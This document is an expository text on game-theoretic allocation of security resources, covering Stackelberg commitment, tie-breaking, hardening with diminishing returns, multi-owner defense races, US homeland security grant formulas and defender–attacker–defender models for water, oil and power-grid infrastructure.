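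When defenders follow schedules, calculated coverage can also exceed what any roster can deliver. In an example adapted from Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, four plants stand at the corners of a square. One inspector can visit either the two northern plants or the two southern ones, and another can visit either pair of diagonally opposite plants. If each picks a pair by tossing a coin, each inspector visits every plant with probability 0.5, which appears to add up to full coverage. But any northern or southern pair shares one plant with any diagonal pair, so the two inspectors reach only three of the four plants on any given day, and average coverage can't exceed 0.75.

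A planner who wants the true optimum therefore has to work with whole rosters again, and the number of rosters grows very quickly. The table gives Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's results for a single attack. "Fast" means that the computing time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. "NP-hard" means that a fast exact method would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no fast exact method is known. The NP-hard cases remain NP-hard even in zero-sum games.

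| Targets one resource can cover at once | All resources alike | Resources with different abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Up to two | Fast | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

These results describe the worst case, and real problems are usually easier to solve. Sinha and colleagues describe a common technique in which the computer starts with a few rosters, solves the game using only those, and adds another roster only if it would improve the answer. Methods of this kind have made very large problems manageable, including airport passenger screening, where the defender has more than 10³³ possible plans. A state office with a few dozen plants and a handful of inspectors could probably solve its problem exactly.

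Having several possible kinds of attacker makes the calculation harder in a different way. Suppose the defender knows only that the attacker is a criminal gang with probability 0.7 or a foreign military unit with probability 0.3, each with its own payoffs. Conitzer (2026) reports in *Open problem* that finding the best commitment is then NP-hard even when every team covers a single target. Finding a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution when both sides move at once, seems easier. Conitzer's group has an algorithm that looks fast, although nobody has proved that it always is. In ordinary two-player games, by contrast, the best commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is hard.

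### What commitment is worth

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. It describes players who choose without seeing each other's plans. A defender can do better by revealing its plan first, even though this seems to give something away. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows this with a small game. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

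| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader does better with Up than with Down whichever column the follower picks (1 instead of 0 if Left, 3 instead of 2 if Right). A follower who has to guess the leader's move will expect Up and play Left, so the leader gets 1.

Now suppose the leader commits to choosing between Up and Down by a fair coin toss, and the follower knows this. The follower expects 0.5 from either Left or Right, so Right is a best response. If the follower plays Right, the leader gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, or 2.5 on average. The leader has gained 1.5 by committing to play a worse row half the time.

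The follower has to believe the leader's promise. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would do better to play Up every time and collect 3. A follower who suspects this will do better to switch back to Left, which returns the leader's payoff to 1. A defender earns trust by sticking to the announced odds long enough for observers to confirm them.

Committing to a random plan never hurts the leader, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, because the leader could always commit to a Nash strategy. Committing to a single action can hurt badly, as it does for a player who announces "rock" before a game of rock, paper, scissors and loses.

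In security games, commitment usually changes much less than it does here. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes a single target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. The defender can then use the same coverage whether or not the attacker has studied the defenses. They also proved that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, as levelling does. If every team can cover any single target, only one coverage vector achieves this minimum, apart from rare coincidences in the payoffs.

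In these games, then, the defender's own losses play no part in setting the coverage. Suppose some coverage leaves the attacker's best payoff higher than it needs to be. Then the defender has enough protection to raise coverage a little on every target in the attack set while keeping them equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker still strikes one of them, but that target is now better protected, so the defender is better off. The coverage is optimal only when no such improvement remains, and that point depends on the attacker's payoffs alone. Powell's advice to level what the attacker stands to gain is equivalent.

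Commitment can still influence which of the tied targets the attacker strikes. In the two-team example, all four targets are worth exactly 0 to the attacker at the optimal coverage. If the attacker can't see the coverage, then in the Nash equilibrium the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2 about 41% of the time each, target 3 about 14% and target 4 about 5%. The defender has no reason to move a team only if attacks follow that mix, and the defender's expected payoff is about −1.32. If the defender instead commits to the same coverage and the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets −0.5.

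The link between the two solutions may no longer hold when schedules are rigid. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single team must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. Attacking target 1 gives the attacker 5 if it is uncovered and 2 if it is covered, while attacking target 2 gives 4 if uncovered and 3 if covered. The attacker can get at most 1 from target 3 or 4. The defender gets 9 from an attack on target 1 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered, but −3 from an attack on target 2 if it is uncovered and −2 if it is covered.

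If the team always guards targets 1 and 2, the attacker prefers target 2 and the defender gets −2. That is the Nash outcome, since without commitment the team has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4. The best commitment is to guard targets 1 and 2 only half the time. Each is then worth 3.5 to the attacker, who strikes target 1 because ties are broken in the defender's favor, and the defender gets 9.5. The team spends the other half of its time guarding targets 3 and 4, which no attacker wants, to keep target 1 attractive.

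Korzhyk and colleagues found that in random games with schedules, the best commitment was almost always a Nash strategy. Exceptions are much more common when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

### What hangs on a tie

The leader's 2.5 in the two-by-two game depends on how the follower chooses between two options that are equally good for the follower. If the follower picks Left, the leader gets 1 when the coin lands on Up and 0 when it lands on Down. That averages 0.5, less than the 1 the leader would have gotten without committing.

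The leader can break the tie by playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower then expects 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, and so strictly prefers Right. The leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 raise this to 2.499. The leader can get as close to 2.5 as desired but can't be sure of reaching it, so there is no best plan without a rule for ties. Condition 2 supplies that rule so that a best plan exists.

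Security games routinely produce ties because levelling creates them. In the two-team example, the four tied targets are worth −0.5, −1.67, −1.5 and −4.67 to the defender. The defender loses more than nine times as much if the attacker chooses target 4 instead of target 1. The defender can again break the tie by lowering the coverage of target 1 from 0.5 to 0.49. The attacker then expects 0.02 from target 1 and no more than 0 from any other target, so the attacker chooses target 1 and the defender gets −0.51.

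Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, proved that this adjustment always works if resources can skip targets on their schedules and the target has some coverage that can be reduced. It can fail if schedules are rigid. In one example, a single patrol covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The attacker gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 for successful attacks on targets 1 to 4, respectively, and −1, −2, −3 and −8 for failed ones. The defender wants the attacker to choose target 2, where the defender gains 100 by stopping the attack and loses nothing by failing to stop it.

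The strong Stackelberg equilibrium sends the patrol to the first three targets half the time. All three are then worth 0 to the attacker, target 4 is worth −2, and the defender expects 50 from an attack on target 2. But no small change in coverage makes the attacker choose target 2. The attacker prefers target 3 if the patrol covers the three targets slightly less often and target 1 if it covers them slightly more often, and the defender gets roughly 0 in both cases. The most the defender can secure is about 8.8, by covering the three targets with probability 9/14 and drawing the attack to target 4.

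The payoffs are contrived, but the problem also occurs in random games. Guo and colleagues generated games with 400 to 800 targets, three or five patrols and rigid routes, in ten different settings. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium payoff was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of the games. In 4% to 14%, a different plan would have secured more. Planners who use the equilibrium payoff to decide how many patrols to buy could therefore buy too few. The remedy is to find the plan with the best secured payoff, which takes about as much computing as finding the ordinary equilibrium.

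In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that random commitments normally depend on how the follower breaks ties. They call an equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. A *pure* commitment always takes the same action, while a *mixed* one randomizes. Their theorem fixes the follower's payoffs and draws each of the leader's at random from a continuous range, such as all numbers between 0 and 1. With probability one, there is then a single best commitment, and it is either pure or unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, the best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

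The two-by-two game illustrates why. When the leader's best commitment mixes actions, it leaves the follower with at least two best responses, because otherwise the leader could gain by shifting the odds. The leader is safe only if those responses give it exactly the same payoff, which almost never happens when payoffs are random. In the two-by-two game, a half-and-half commitment would be stable only if the leader's payoffs in the Left and Right columns had the same sum. They add up to 1 and 5, so the wrong response lowers the leader's expected payoff by 2, half the difference. Bulinski and colleagues also show that the loss is seldom tiny, since the probability of a loss below a given small size shrinks in proportion to that size.

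The fix still secures nearly the full value, but the leader can lose most of it if the follower makes a small mistake. With odds of 49 to 51, the follower loses only 0.02 by playing Left, and a follower who misjudges by that much leaves the leader with 0.49. The leader can widen this margin by accepting a slightly lower payoff. Odds of 40 to 60 give the leader 2.4 instead of 2.49, and the follower then loses 0.2 by playing Left. How wide the margin should be depends on how imperfectly attackers choose.

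Bulinski and colleagues warn security planners against relying on favorable tie-breaks, but their theorem doesn't strictly cover security games because it assumes that every cell of the leader's payoff table can take any value. With four sites and one team, the table has 16 cells, one for each combination of guarded site and attacked site. The defender's payoff depends only on which site is attacked and whether it is covered, so those cells contain only eight distinct numbers. Larger games have even more repetition. Drawing every cell at random would essentially never produce a security game, so a result about almost all games could in principle fail for every security game.

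A similar argument gives the same result, though, for the simplest security games, in which any team can cover any single target. In these games the attacker's payoffs alone determine the best coverage. If those are fixed and the defender's eight payoffs are drawn at random, the defender's expected payoffs at two tied targets will almost surely differ, because each depends on that target's own two numbers. The best commitment is then unstable whenever the attack set has more than one target. However, Guo and colleagues' adjustment works in these games, so the defender can create a margin. In the two-team example, lowering the coverage of target 1 to 0.4 lowers the defender's expected payoff by 0.1 and leaves every other target at least 0.2 worse for the attacker than target 1. Ties are more dangerous when schedules are rigid, because the defender may then be unable to create a margin.

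In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks a tie, because targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. In the four-site example, which is zero-sum, the office loses 47.1 whether the attacker chooses A, B or C. Tie-breaking matters little in games that are nearly zero-sum. If the attacker's gain is always within 5 points of the office's loss, the office loses at most 10 points more under the worst way of breaking a tie than under the best.

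## Lasting improvements and separate owners

Most hardening can't be moved between sites the way a team can, because a patch installed at A does nothing for B. The office could still choose the site by lottery, but only once per round of spending, and an attacker who learned the result could use it until the next round. The office therefore needs a plan for lasting improvements that still works when the attacker can see it.

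The first improvements at a site usually achieve the most. Suppose each small measure, such as a second proof of identity at login, stops a tenth of the attacks that get past the measures already in place. Ten measures then leave 35% of attacks successful, and ten more reduce that to 12%. A smooth version of this pattern sets an attack's chance of success at e^(−*x*), where *x* is the amount spent at the site and e is about 2.718. Spending one unit leaves a 37% chance of success and spending two leaves 14%, but no amount brings it to zero. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Cost of Equity in Homeland Security Resource Allocation*, used this formula to study how the United States divides anti-terrorism money among its cities.

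In the four-site example, the expected loss from an attack becomes *v* × e^(−*x*), and levelling works much as before. The first 0.22 of the unit goes to A and lowers its expected loss from 100 to 80, the same as B's. Equal spending now cuts both losses by the same fraction, so the office splits the remaining 0.78 evenly. A ends up with 0.61 and B with 0.39, and an attack on either has an expected loss of 54.2. C gets nothing, because even an attack certain to succeed there would do only 50 in damage. If the office had a second unit, C would also get a share.

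| Units to spend | A | B | C | D | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 19.6 |

The first unit reduces the worst loss by 45.8 and the fourth by only 7.5. Later measures catch fewer attacks, and more sites have to share each new unit.

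The same plan is the best one against lightning that is equally likely to strike any site. A little more spending removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss at a site, so it does the most good where that loss is largest, which is also where the attacker would strike. With the straight-line protection of the earlier example, the best plans for lightning and for an attacker were very different. They agree here only because of this formula and the equal odds. An office that expected lightning to favor D would still spend its money in the wrong place to defend against an attacker.

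### Fixed costs

Before an engineer can improve anything at a plant, someone has to learn how the plant works and schedule a shutdown. Suppose this setup takes 0.2 units at each site where the office does any work. A budget of one unit then leaves a worst loss of 66.3 instead of 54.2. Some budget increases also leave the worst loss unchanged. With 1.56 units, the losses at A and B both fall to 50, the same as at C. The next 0.2 units cover only the setup at C, so the worst loss is the same with 1.75 units as with 1.56.

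If starting work at a site takes 0.5 units, one unit can't improve two sites, because starting at both would use all of it. The office can use 0.72 units to lower A's expected loss to 80, but the remaining 0.28 is too little to start at B, and more work at A would only send the attacker to B. The office should ask for a larger budget or save the remainder for next year.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, called the assumption of diminishing returns crucial to their analysis but acknowledged that it may not hold when defenses need a minimum investment before they work well. Patching operational technology often seems to fit this exception, because the work of testing and installing a patch gives no protection until it is finished.

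### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

Most of the models so far assume that the defender knows what each site is worth to the attacker. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, dropped that assumption. In their model, the defender moves first and pays for improvements at several sites. It either divides a fixed budget or spends as much as seems worthwhile, counting the money as part of the loss. More spending always lowers the chance of a successful attack, but with diminishing returns and never to zero.

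The attacker then sees what the defender has done. Bier (2005), in an earlier report also called *Choosing What to Protect*, described this assumption as conservative, though perhaps not overly so for costly building work. The attacker strikes only one site, perhaps because an attempt exhausts its resources or leads to capture. If an attack on site *i* succeeds, the defender loses *d*ᵢ and the attacker gains *a*ᵢ; otherwise both payoffs are zero. The attacker chooses the site where *a*ᵢ times the chance of success is highest.

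The attacker knows the defender's losses, but the defender has only a probability distribution over the attacker's values, which can differ from those losses for many reasons. Bier cites the view that al-Qaeda would favor landmarks that people in the Middle East recognize, such as the Statue of Liberty, more than the damage from losing them would explain. The model also assumes that defenses don't change the attacker's values, so it excludes hackers who prefer well-guarded systems for the challenge.

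Under these assumptions, diminishing returns mean that there is a single equilibrium and the defender has no reason to randomize. For example, if two sites are alike, putting half a unit of defense at each gives an attack a 0.61 chance of success, while putting the whole unit at one site chosen by coin toss gives it an average chance of 0.68.

A two-site example shows what can go wrong when the two sides' values differ.

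| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss if an attack succeeds | 10 | 100 |
| Value of a success to the attacker | 30 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 1 | 0.7 |

The attacker expects to gain 30 from site 1 and 28 from site 2, so it attacks site 1, and the defender's expected loss is 10. Suppose the defender now halves the chance that an attack on site 1 succeeds. The attacker expects only 15 there and moves to site 2, where the defender's expected loss is 0.7 × 100 = 70. The defender is worse off even if the improvement cost nothing. Bier calls such a site "too secure" and notes that a defender who can't improve the other site may do better to throw money away than to spend it on protecting this one further.

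In the example above, the defender knows the attacker's values, so the switch is abrupt. Now suppose instead that site 1 is worth anything from 0 to 60 to the attacker, with every value equally likely, and site 2 is still worth 40.

| Chance of success at site 1 | Chance of success at site 2 | Probability that the attacker chooses site 1 | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 53% | 38.0 |
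| 0.5 | 0.7 | 7% | 65.7 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 77% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 97% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 9.9 |

Halving an attack's chance of success at site 1 still raises the expected loss, though by less, while halving it at site 2 cuts the loss by more than half. The defender should therefore leave site 1 undefended. The last two rows show that even the valuable site can be too secure. At a success chance of 0.05, the few attackers who still choose site 2 almost always fail, so pushing them to undefended site 1 slightly raises the expected loss.

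Bier reports that this holds for every site in the model, however important. But the gain from easing protection at site 2 is about 0.1, far less than the error in any real estimate of losses. In practice, the warning applies to low-value sites near high-value ones. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, which builds on this model, lists the defender's aims as protection, deterrence and deflecting attacks to less important targets. A defender who tries to deflect attacks needs to be right about which targets are less important.

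### Large numbers of sites

Hardening becomes less worthwhile as the number of sites grows. Suppose there are *N* identical sites, a successful attack on any site costs 100, and each unit of hardening costs 5. The defender doesn't know which site the attacker prefers, so to the defender each has a 1/*N* chance of being the target. With one site, the defender should buy three units, which leaves an attack with a 0.05 chance of success. With ten sites, the defender should buy about 0.7 units for each, which leaves a 0.5 chance. With 20 or more, the first bit of hardening at any site costs at least as much as it saves, so the defender should protect none.

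Bier and her coauthors proved a general version of this result. They also found that when one site differs from many identical ones, and the attacker is more likely to choose it than any other, the defender should act almost as if it were the only site. Bier's example is a country with one large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. Any particular small system is unlikely to be the target because there are so many.

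This argument counts against hardening hundreds of water utilities one at a time, but it assumes a single attack. If criminals attack more often when there are more poorly protected sites, each site's chance of being attacked doesn't shrink as *N* grows. The cost per site also falls if one repair can serve many sites, as a fix to shared software can.

For large numbers of targets, Bier recommends making attacks more costly for the attacker, for example through better intelligence or the threat of retaliation. An attacker with other options will strike only if the expected gain exceeds some threshold. If that threshold is 50 in the four-site example, one unit leaves an expected gain of 54.2, so the attacker still strikes. With 1.17 units, the expected gain at every site is just below 50, so the attacker does not strike and the loss falls to zero.

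Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, found a similar threshold in a model with a single defender. If the system starts out fairly secure, the defender should go "all in" by spending enough that the attacker makes no effort. If it starts out more vulnerable, the best choice is either to go all in or to spend much less, in some cases nothing.

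Higher costs for attackers don't always justify more hardening. When attacks are cheap, a rise in their cost makes hardening more useful because it can now deter some of them. When attacks are already expensive, they are rare, so further hardening prevents little. This is why countries spend little on defending against their allies. However, *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) puts the fixed cost of adopting AI for attacks at about zero today, so more attackers will find attacks worthwhile.

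An attacker who isn't deterred may also try harder. Hausken, in a paper also called *Choosing what to protect*, objected that Bier and her coauthors left out how much effort the attacker makes. Zhuang and Bier included it and found that stronger defenses can either discourage attackers or make them try harder to offset their lower chance of success. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* also gives the attacker a limited budget to divide among targets.

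In Bono's model, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also degrades the defender's AI, for instance by learning to evade its detection. The more AI the defender has deployed, the more there is to degrade, so for some values of the model's parameters, the attacker's optimal effort rises at first as the defender spends more and falls only once the defenses are strong. Bono derived this from assumed formulas that were not estimated from attack data, so it is unclear where a real utility would be on that curve.

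### When each site has its own owner

Suppose that different companies own sites 1 and 2. The owner of site 1 gains 10 by halving the attacker's chance of success there, but the owner of site 2 goes from losing nothing to an expected loss of 70. The owner of site 2 can respond by cutting the attacker's chance there below 0.375, which sends the attacker back to site 1. The owner of site 1 then has a reason to spend more, and so on. This can happen without either owner wishing the other harm, as long as each cares less about the other's losses than about its own.

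Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, worked out how far such a race can go. In their simplest model, each owner has one site, protection stops an attack, and the attacker strikes the least protected site, choosing at random among ties. Suppose there are ten utilities, a successful attack costs its victim 100, and full protection costs 30. If all ten are half protected, any one of them can escape attack by spending slightly more than the others. Each has the same incentive, so spending rises until all are fully protected, at a total cost of 300. No utility can gain by dropping out, because it would save 30 but be attacked and lose 100. If none had spent anything, their total loss would have been only 100.

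The *price of anarchy* is the cost of separate decisions divided by the cost of the best joint decision. Here it is 3, and with 20 utilities it would be 6. In a more general version of the model, where a site that nobody attacks has a value of its own, the ratio normally stays below a fixed limit, partly because the waste is measured against a larger total. Owners still overprotect, and Bier reports the same tendency when owners don't know what the attacker wants. With very many identical sites, a single defender would spend nothing, but separate owners' total spending may grow without limit as sites are added.

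There is less evidence that this happens in practice. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have deflected some risk onto private carriers such as FedEx when it made the mail more secure, but gives no data. Small water utilities don't overprotect themselves. Many can't afford to join a race, and three other factors lead owners to spend too little.

First, an owner may bear only part of the loss. Suppose a successful attack costs a utility 10 and its town, including the utility, 100. If an attack is certain and a unit of hardening costs 5, the utility will buy 0.7 units, leaving the attacker a 0.5 chance of success. The town would want it to buy three units, which would cut that chance to 0.05. Second, protection at one site can make others safer, as when a clean computer doesn't pass on a virus, so each owner hopes that the others will pay. Third, shared detection has the same problem.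 An attack campaign may be visible only to someone who can compare signals from many organizations, but each organization that contributes data gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono concludes that companies spend too much on private defenses and too little on shared detection, but he argues this from the logic of his model and proved neither half for a market with many defenders.

A central allocator can account for the losses that owners impose on each other and move money to where it does the most good. *Morshed* (2020) compared joint and separate defense of interconnected control systems and found that joint defense reduced total losses, especially when the owners' budgets were unequal.

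Subsidies can achieve part of the same result without taking decisions away from owners. In the utility and town example, a grant covering 90% of the cost of hardening would lower the utility's price from 5 to 0.5, and the utility would then choose the three units that the town wants. The same grant would do harm in the race among the ten utilities, where each owner already has too much reason to spend. A funder therefore has to know whether the hardening stops attacks or mainly moves them elsewhere. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those over 100 stories. If terrorists then attack 99-story buildings, the public gains almost nothing, but the owners of the tallest towers benefit and still have good reason to lobby for public funding.

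Insurance could help for a similar reason. An insurer that covers many buildings pays whichever one is attacked, so it has little reason to reward measures that only push an attack from one client to another. The usual concern about insurance is that it makes owners careless.

Central allocators also have weaknesses. *Resource Allocation for Homeland Defense* (2012) points out that the federal government generally depends on state and local agencies for information about their risks and the cost of defenses. Agencies that want money have a reason to overstate both. Agencies within one government may also consider only their own sector, so that aviation security officials ignore the risk they push onto railways. A legislature may divide money by a rule that has little to do with risk.

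### The grant dispute

After 2001, Congress guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the main federal homeland security grants, and these equal shares took up almost 40% of the money. In 2004, general grants came to $37.94 per person in Wyoming and $5.03 in California. Some states copied the approach. Almost a third of US states distributed federal money for emergency responders without considering need or any risk factor except population, and California gave each of its counties a base amount of $5,000. A rural official in Washington state complained that "we're getting stuff we won't use" while the real threat was in Seattle. A separate program for high-risk cities was meant to correct the imbalance, but its list grew from seven cities to 80 in about a year.

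Shan and Zhuang estimated the cost of dividing defense money equally. They used published estimates of potential property damage from terrorism in 47 urban areas and the $675 million those areas received from the cities program in 2004. They modeled an attack's chance of success with the formula e^(−*x*), with each extra million dollars cutting the remaining chance by about 1%. They reserved part of the money for equal shares and used the rest to reduce the highest expected losses to a common level.

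| Share of money split equally | Cities that receive more than an equal share | Expected loss if the attacker chooses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 26.5 |
| 40% | 3 | 34.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 357.8 |

If nothing were reserved, New York would get $299 million and 41 of the 47 areas would get nothing. New York actually received $47 million, or 7% of the money, although it had 52% of the estimated damage. By the same formula, that would leave an expected loss of about $258 million there. These figures are only illustrative, because Shan and Zhuang assumed the effectiveness of spending rather than measured it, the damage estimates leave out deaths, and the calculation leaves out cities' own spending on protection.

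Officials from small states answered that their citizens have a right to the same protection as anyone else. This objection is hard to dismiss. In the four-site example, with one unit of hardening, an attack on A succeeds 54% of the time, while an attack on D is certain to succeed. The office can reply that an attack on D would still do less damage than one on A (20 against 54.2), and that equalizing expected losses among the defended sites is a form of fairness. But this compares whole sites, and a household at D that loses its water is no better off because fewer neighbors have lost theirs. The office can also say that the attacker won't choose D, but that is true only if the attacker's goals are roughly what the office thinks they are.

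Some attackers may not weigh targets at all, in which case spending on low-risk places could prevent real attacks. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) tested this with the same cities. Planning for a fully strategic attacker generally led to lower losses than planning for a non-strategic one, even when the attacker was much more likely to be non-strategic. This weakens the security case for equal shares but doesn't affect the claim about rights.

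The 0.75% minimum also has a political defense. The economist Benjamin Zycher coined the term "efficient pork" for subsidies that buy the votes needed to fund more urgent work. If senators from small states would otherwise block the whole program, New York may be safer with a wasteful program than with none. Bier cites the reply that this minimum was larger than those in most other federal grant programs, so the votes could probably have been won with less money.

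Shan and Zhuang's estimates suggest that guaranteeing a small share adds much less to the expected loss than guaranteeing a large one. Reserving the first 20% of the money adds $5.6 million and reserving the next 20% adds $7.7 million, but going from there to an equal split of all the money adds more than $300 million. In fiscal year 2008, the guaranteed minimum for each state fell from 0.75% to 0.375%, roughly equivalent to moving from the 40% row of the table to the 20% row.

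## Connected systems and shared software

The models so far give each site a fixed value, so an attack on A causes a loss of 100 whether or not B is still running. That may be true of four unrelated buildings, but in power grids, pipelines and computer networks, the damage from losing one part depends on which other parts still work and can take over its load.

In a simple example, a town needs 100 units of water an hour. One large pump can deliver 50 units and two small pumps can deliver 30 each. All three feed a junction, and two mains run from there to the town, each able to carry 70 units. If the large pump stops, the small ones still deliver 60, so the town is 40 short. If a main breaks, the other can still carry 70, so the town is 30 short. Losing a small pump leaves the town 20 short. A planner who ranks the components by these losses puts the large pump first.

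The ranking is a poor guide when two components fail together.

| Components lost | Water that arrives | Loss | Sum of the two separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mains | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Large pump and a small pump | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Both small pumps | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Large pump and a main | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| A small pump and a main | 70 | 30 | 50 |

Each main is the other's backup, so losing both is far worse than the two separate losses added together. Losing the large pump and a main is no worse than losing the pump alone, because the remaining main can carry everything the small pumps can deliver.

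Suppose the town can harden one component so well that no attack on it succeeds.

| Hardened component | Worst loss if the attacker can hit one component | Worst loss if the attacker can hit two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 |
| Large pump | 30 | 100 |
| A small pump | 40 | 100 |
| A main | 40 | 70 |

Hardening the large pump doesn't help against an attacker who can hit two components, because the attacker breaks both mains. The town should harden a main instead, although each main ranks below the pump. If the town doesn't know whether the attacker can hit one component or two, hardening a main is better when the chance of a double attack is above 25%.

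### Harden, attack, re-route

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, set out a general model for such problems, the defender–attacker–defender model. The defender hardens some components, the attacker sees this and disables some of the others, and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible. In symbols, the defender solves

min over *w* of [ max over *x* of ( min over *y* of *cost* ) ].

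Here *w* is the list of hardened components, *x* is the list of attacked ones, and *y* describes how the operator runs the damaged system, for example how much water goes through each pipe. The cost includes a penalty for demand that the operator can't meet. The innermost step finds the operator's lowest-cost response to a given attack. The middle step finds the attack that makes this cost as high as possible, and the outer step finds the hardening plan that makes the resulting worst-case cost as low as possible. For a double attack on the town, the best plan is to harden a main, which gives a worst-case cost of 70.

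The main addition to the earlier games is the operator's response. If each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of what happens to the others, the simpler defender–attacker model, which omits this last step, is enough.

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly. They call this assumption strong but prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage. They also had evidence that attackers could learn a lot. In about 70 exercises, teams of military officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School used public sources to plan attacks on real systems, and often found everything they needed there.

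The assumption can still lead a defender to spend money defending against attacks that nobody could carry out. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019) points out that the worst sets of failures in such models, especially the large sets, often contain components that are unlikely to fail together. It therefore limits the attacker to components that are close to each other, either on the map or in the network. Distance matters less to someone who attacks over the internet, so it would be more natural to limit that attacker to components that run the same software.

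One of the exercises looked at a section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana, where pumps and pipelines carry emergency oil from two storage sites to refineries and ports. Destroying both sites stops all the oil. If the defender protects a backbone of components that links the sites to the rest of the network, the attacker has to destroy at least seven other components to cut the maximum output below half. Protecting everything within ten miles of each site preserves three quarters of the output against any number of attacks.

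The model also gives reason to doubt priority lists, which many agencies use to decide what to protect first. Ranking items this way assumes that the best plan for a larger budget is the best plan for a smaller one plus an extra item. Brown and colleagues give the example of a community that would station a single bomb-disposal truck in the center but, with money for two, would choose two quite different locations.

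### Two applications to power grids

Brown and colleagues tested the full model on a standard imaginary grid with 48 junctions and 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines, and the defender could harden eight. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000.

| Hardened lines | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines that the attacker would cut in the undefended grid, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
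| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The middle row shows the obvious approach of finding the worst attack, blocking it completely and spending the rest as well as possible. It costs 28% more than the best plan. The best plan hardens only two of the four lines in the original worst attack, and the attacker then leaves the other two alone, presumably because they mattered mainly in combination with the hardened ones.

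*A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) applies the same three steps to an intruder who moves through the grid's computers. The defense is segmentation, which means splitting a network into separate parts so that a break-in at one doesn't open the others. In the model, the intruder starts in the network of the organization that balances supply and demand, then moves to a control center and on to substations, where it can switch off lines, generators and customers. The intruder uses one unit of a fixed budget for each network it enters.

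In a small grid with nine junctions, an intruder who can enter five networks can black out the entire 315-megawatt load. The effect of adding networks depends heavily on where they go.

| Extra networks | Worst loss (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| One at each of the three levels | 315 |
| Two at the control centers | 225 |
| Two at the balancing organization | 190 |

Adding two networks in the right place cuts the loss by 40%, while adding three spread over the levels doesn't reduce it. In a grid with 30 junctions and an intruder who can enter six networks, four well-placed extra networks cut the worst loss from 119.2 to 52.8 megawatts. Arguello and colleagues invented this grid's communication layout, so we can learn from these results how much placement can matter, but not how much a real utility would gain.

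### Data and computing

*Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) advises planners to start with the operator's part of the model, which takes most of the work. For a power grid, they need the capacity of every generator and line, the demand at each junction at several times of the week, and the cost of cutting off each type of customer. For a highway network, they need the number of trips between each pair of places and how drivers choose routes. Planners add the possible attacks and defenses only after this part is done.

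A computer can check every combination in a small problem. With seven bridges around San Francisco Bay, three of them protected and two attacked, there are 735 cases. In the 69-line grid, there are about 8 billion ways to choose eight lines to harden and more than 860,000 ways to choose four to cut. Testing random attacks is a poor substitute for checking every combination. Alderson and colleagues tried 10,000 random attacks of each size on a model of the Soviet railways in the 1950s. Seven well-chosen cuts stop all traffic in that model, but none of the random seven-cut attacks came close to doing so.

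Alderson and colleagues instead alternate between attacks and defenses. In the town's problem, the planner starts with one attack, say on both mains. The best plan against it is to harden a main, which leaves a loss of 30. The worst attack on that plan hits the large pump and a small one, for a loss of 70. The planner then looks for the plan that does best against both attacks, which is again to harden a main, with a loss of 70. Every plan loses at least 70 to one of these two attacks, and no attack on this plan causes a larger loss, so the search ends after two of the ten possible pairs.

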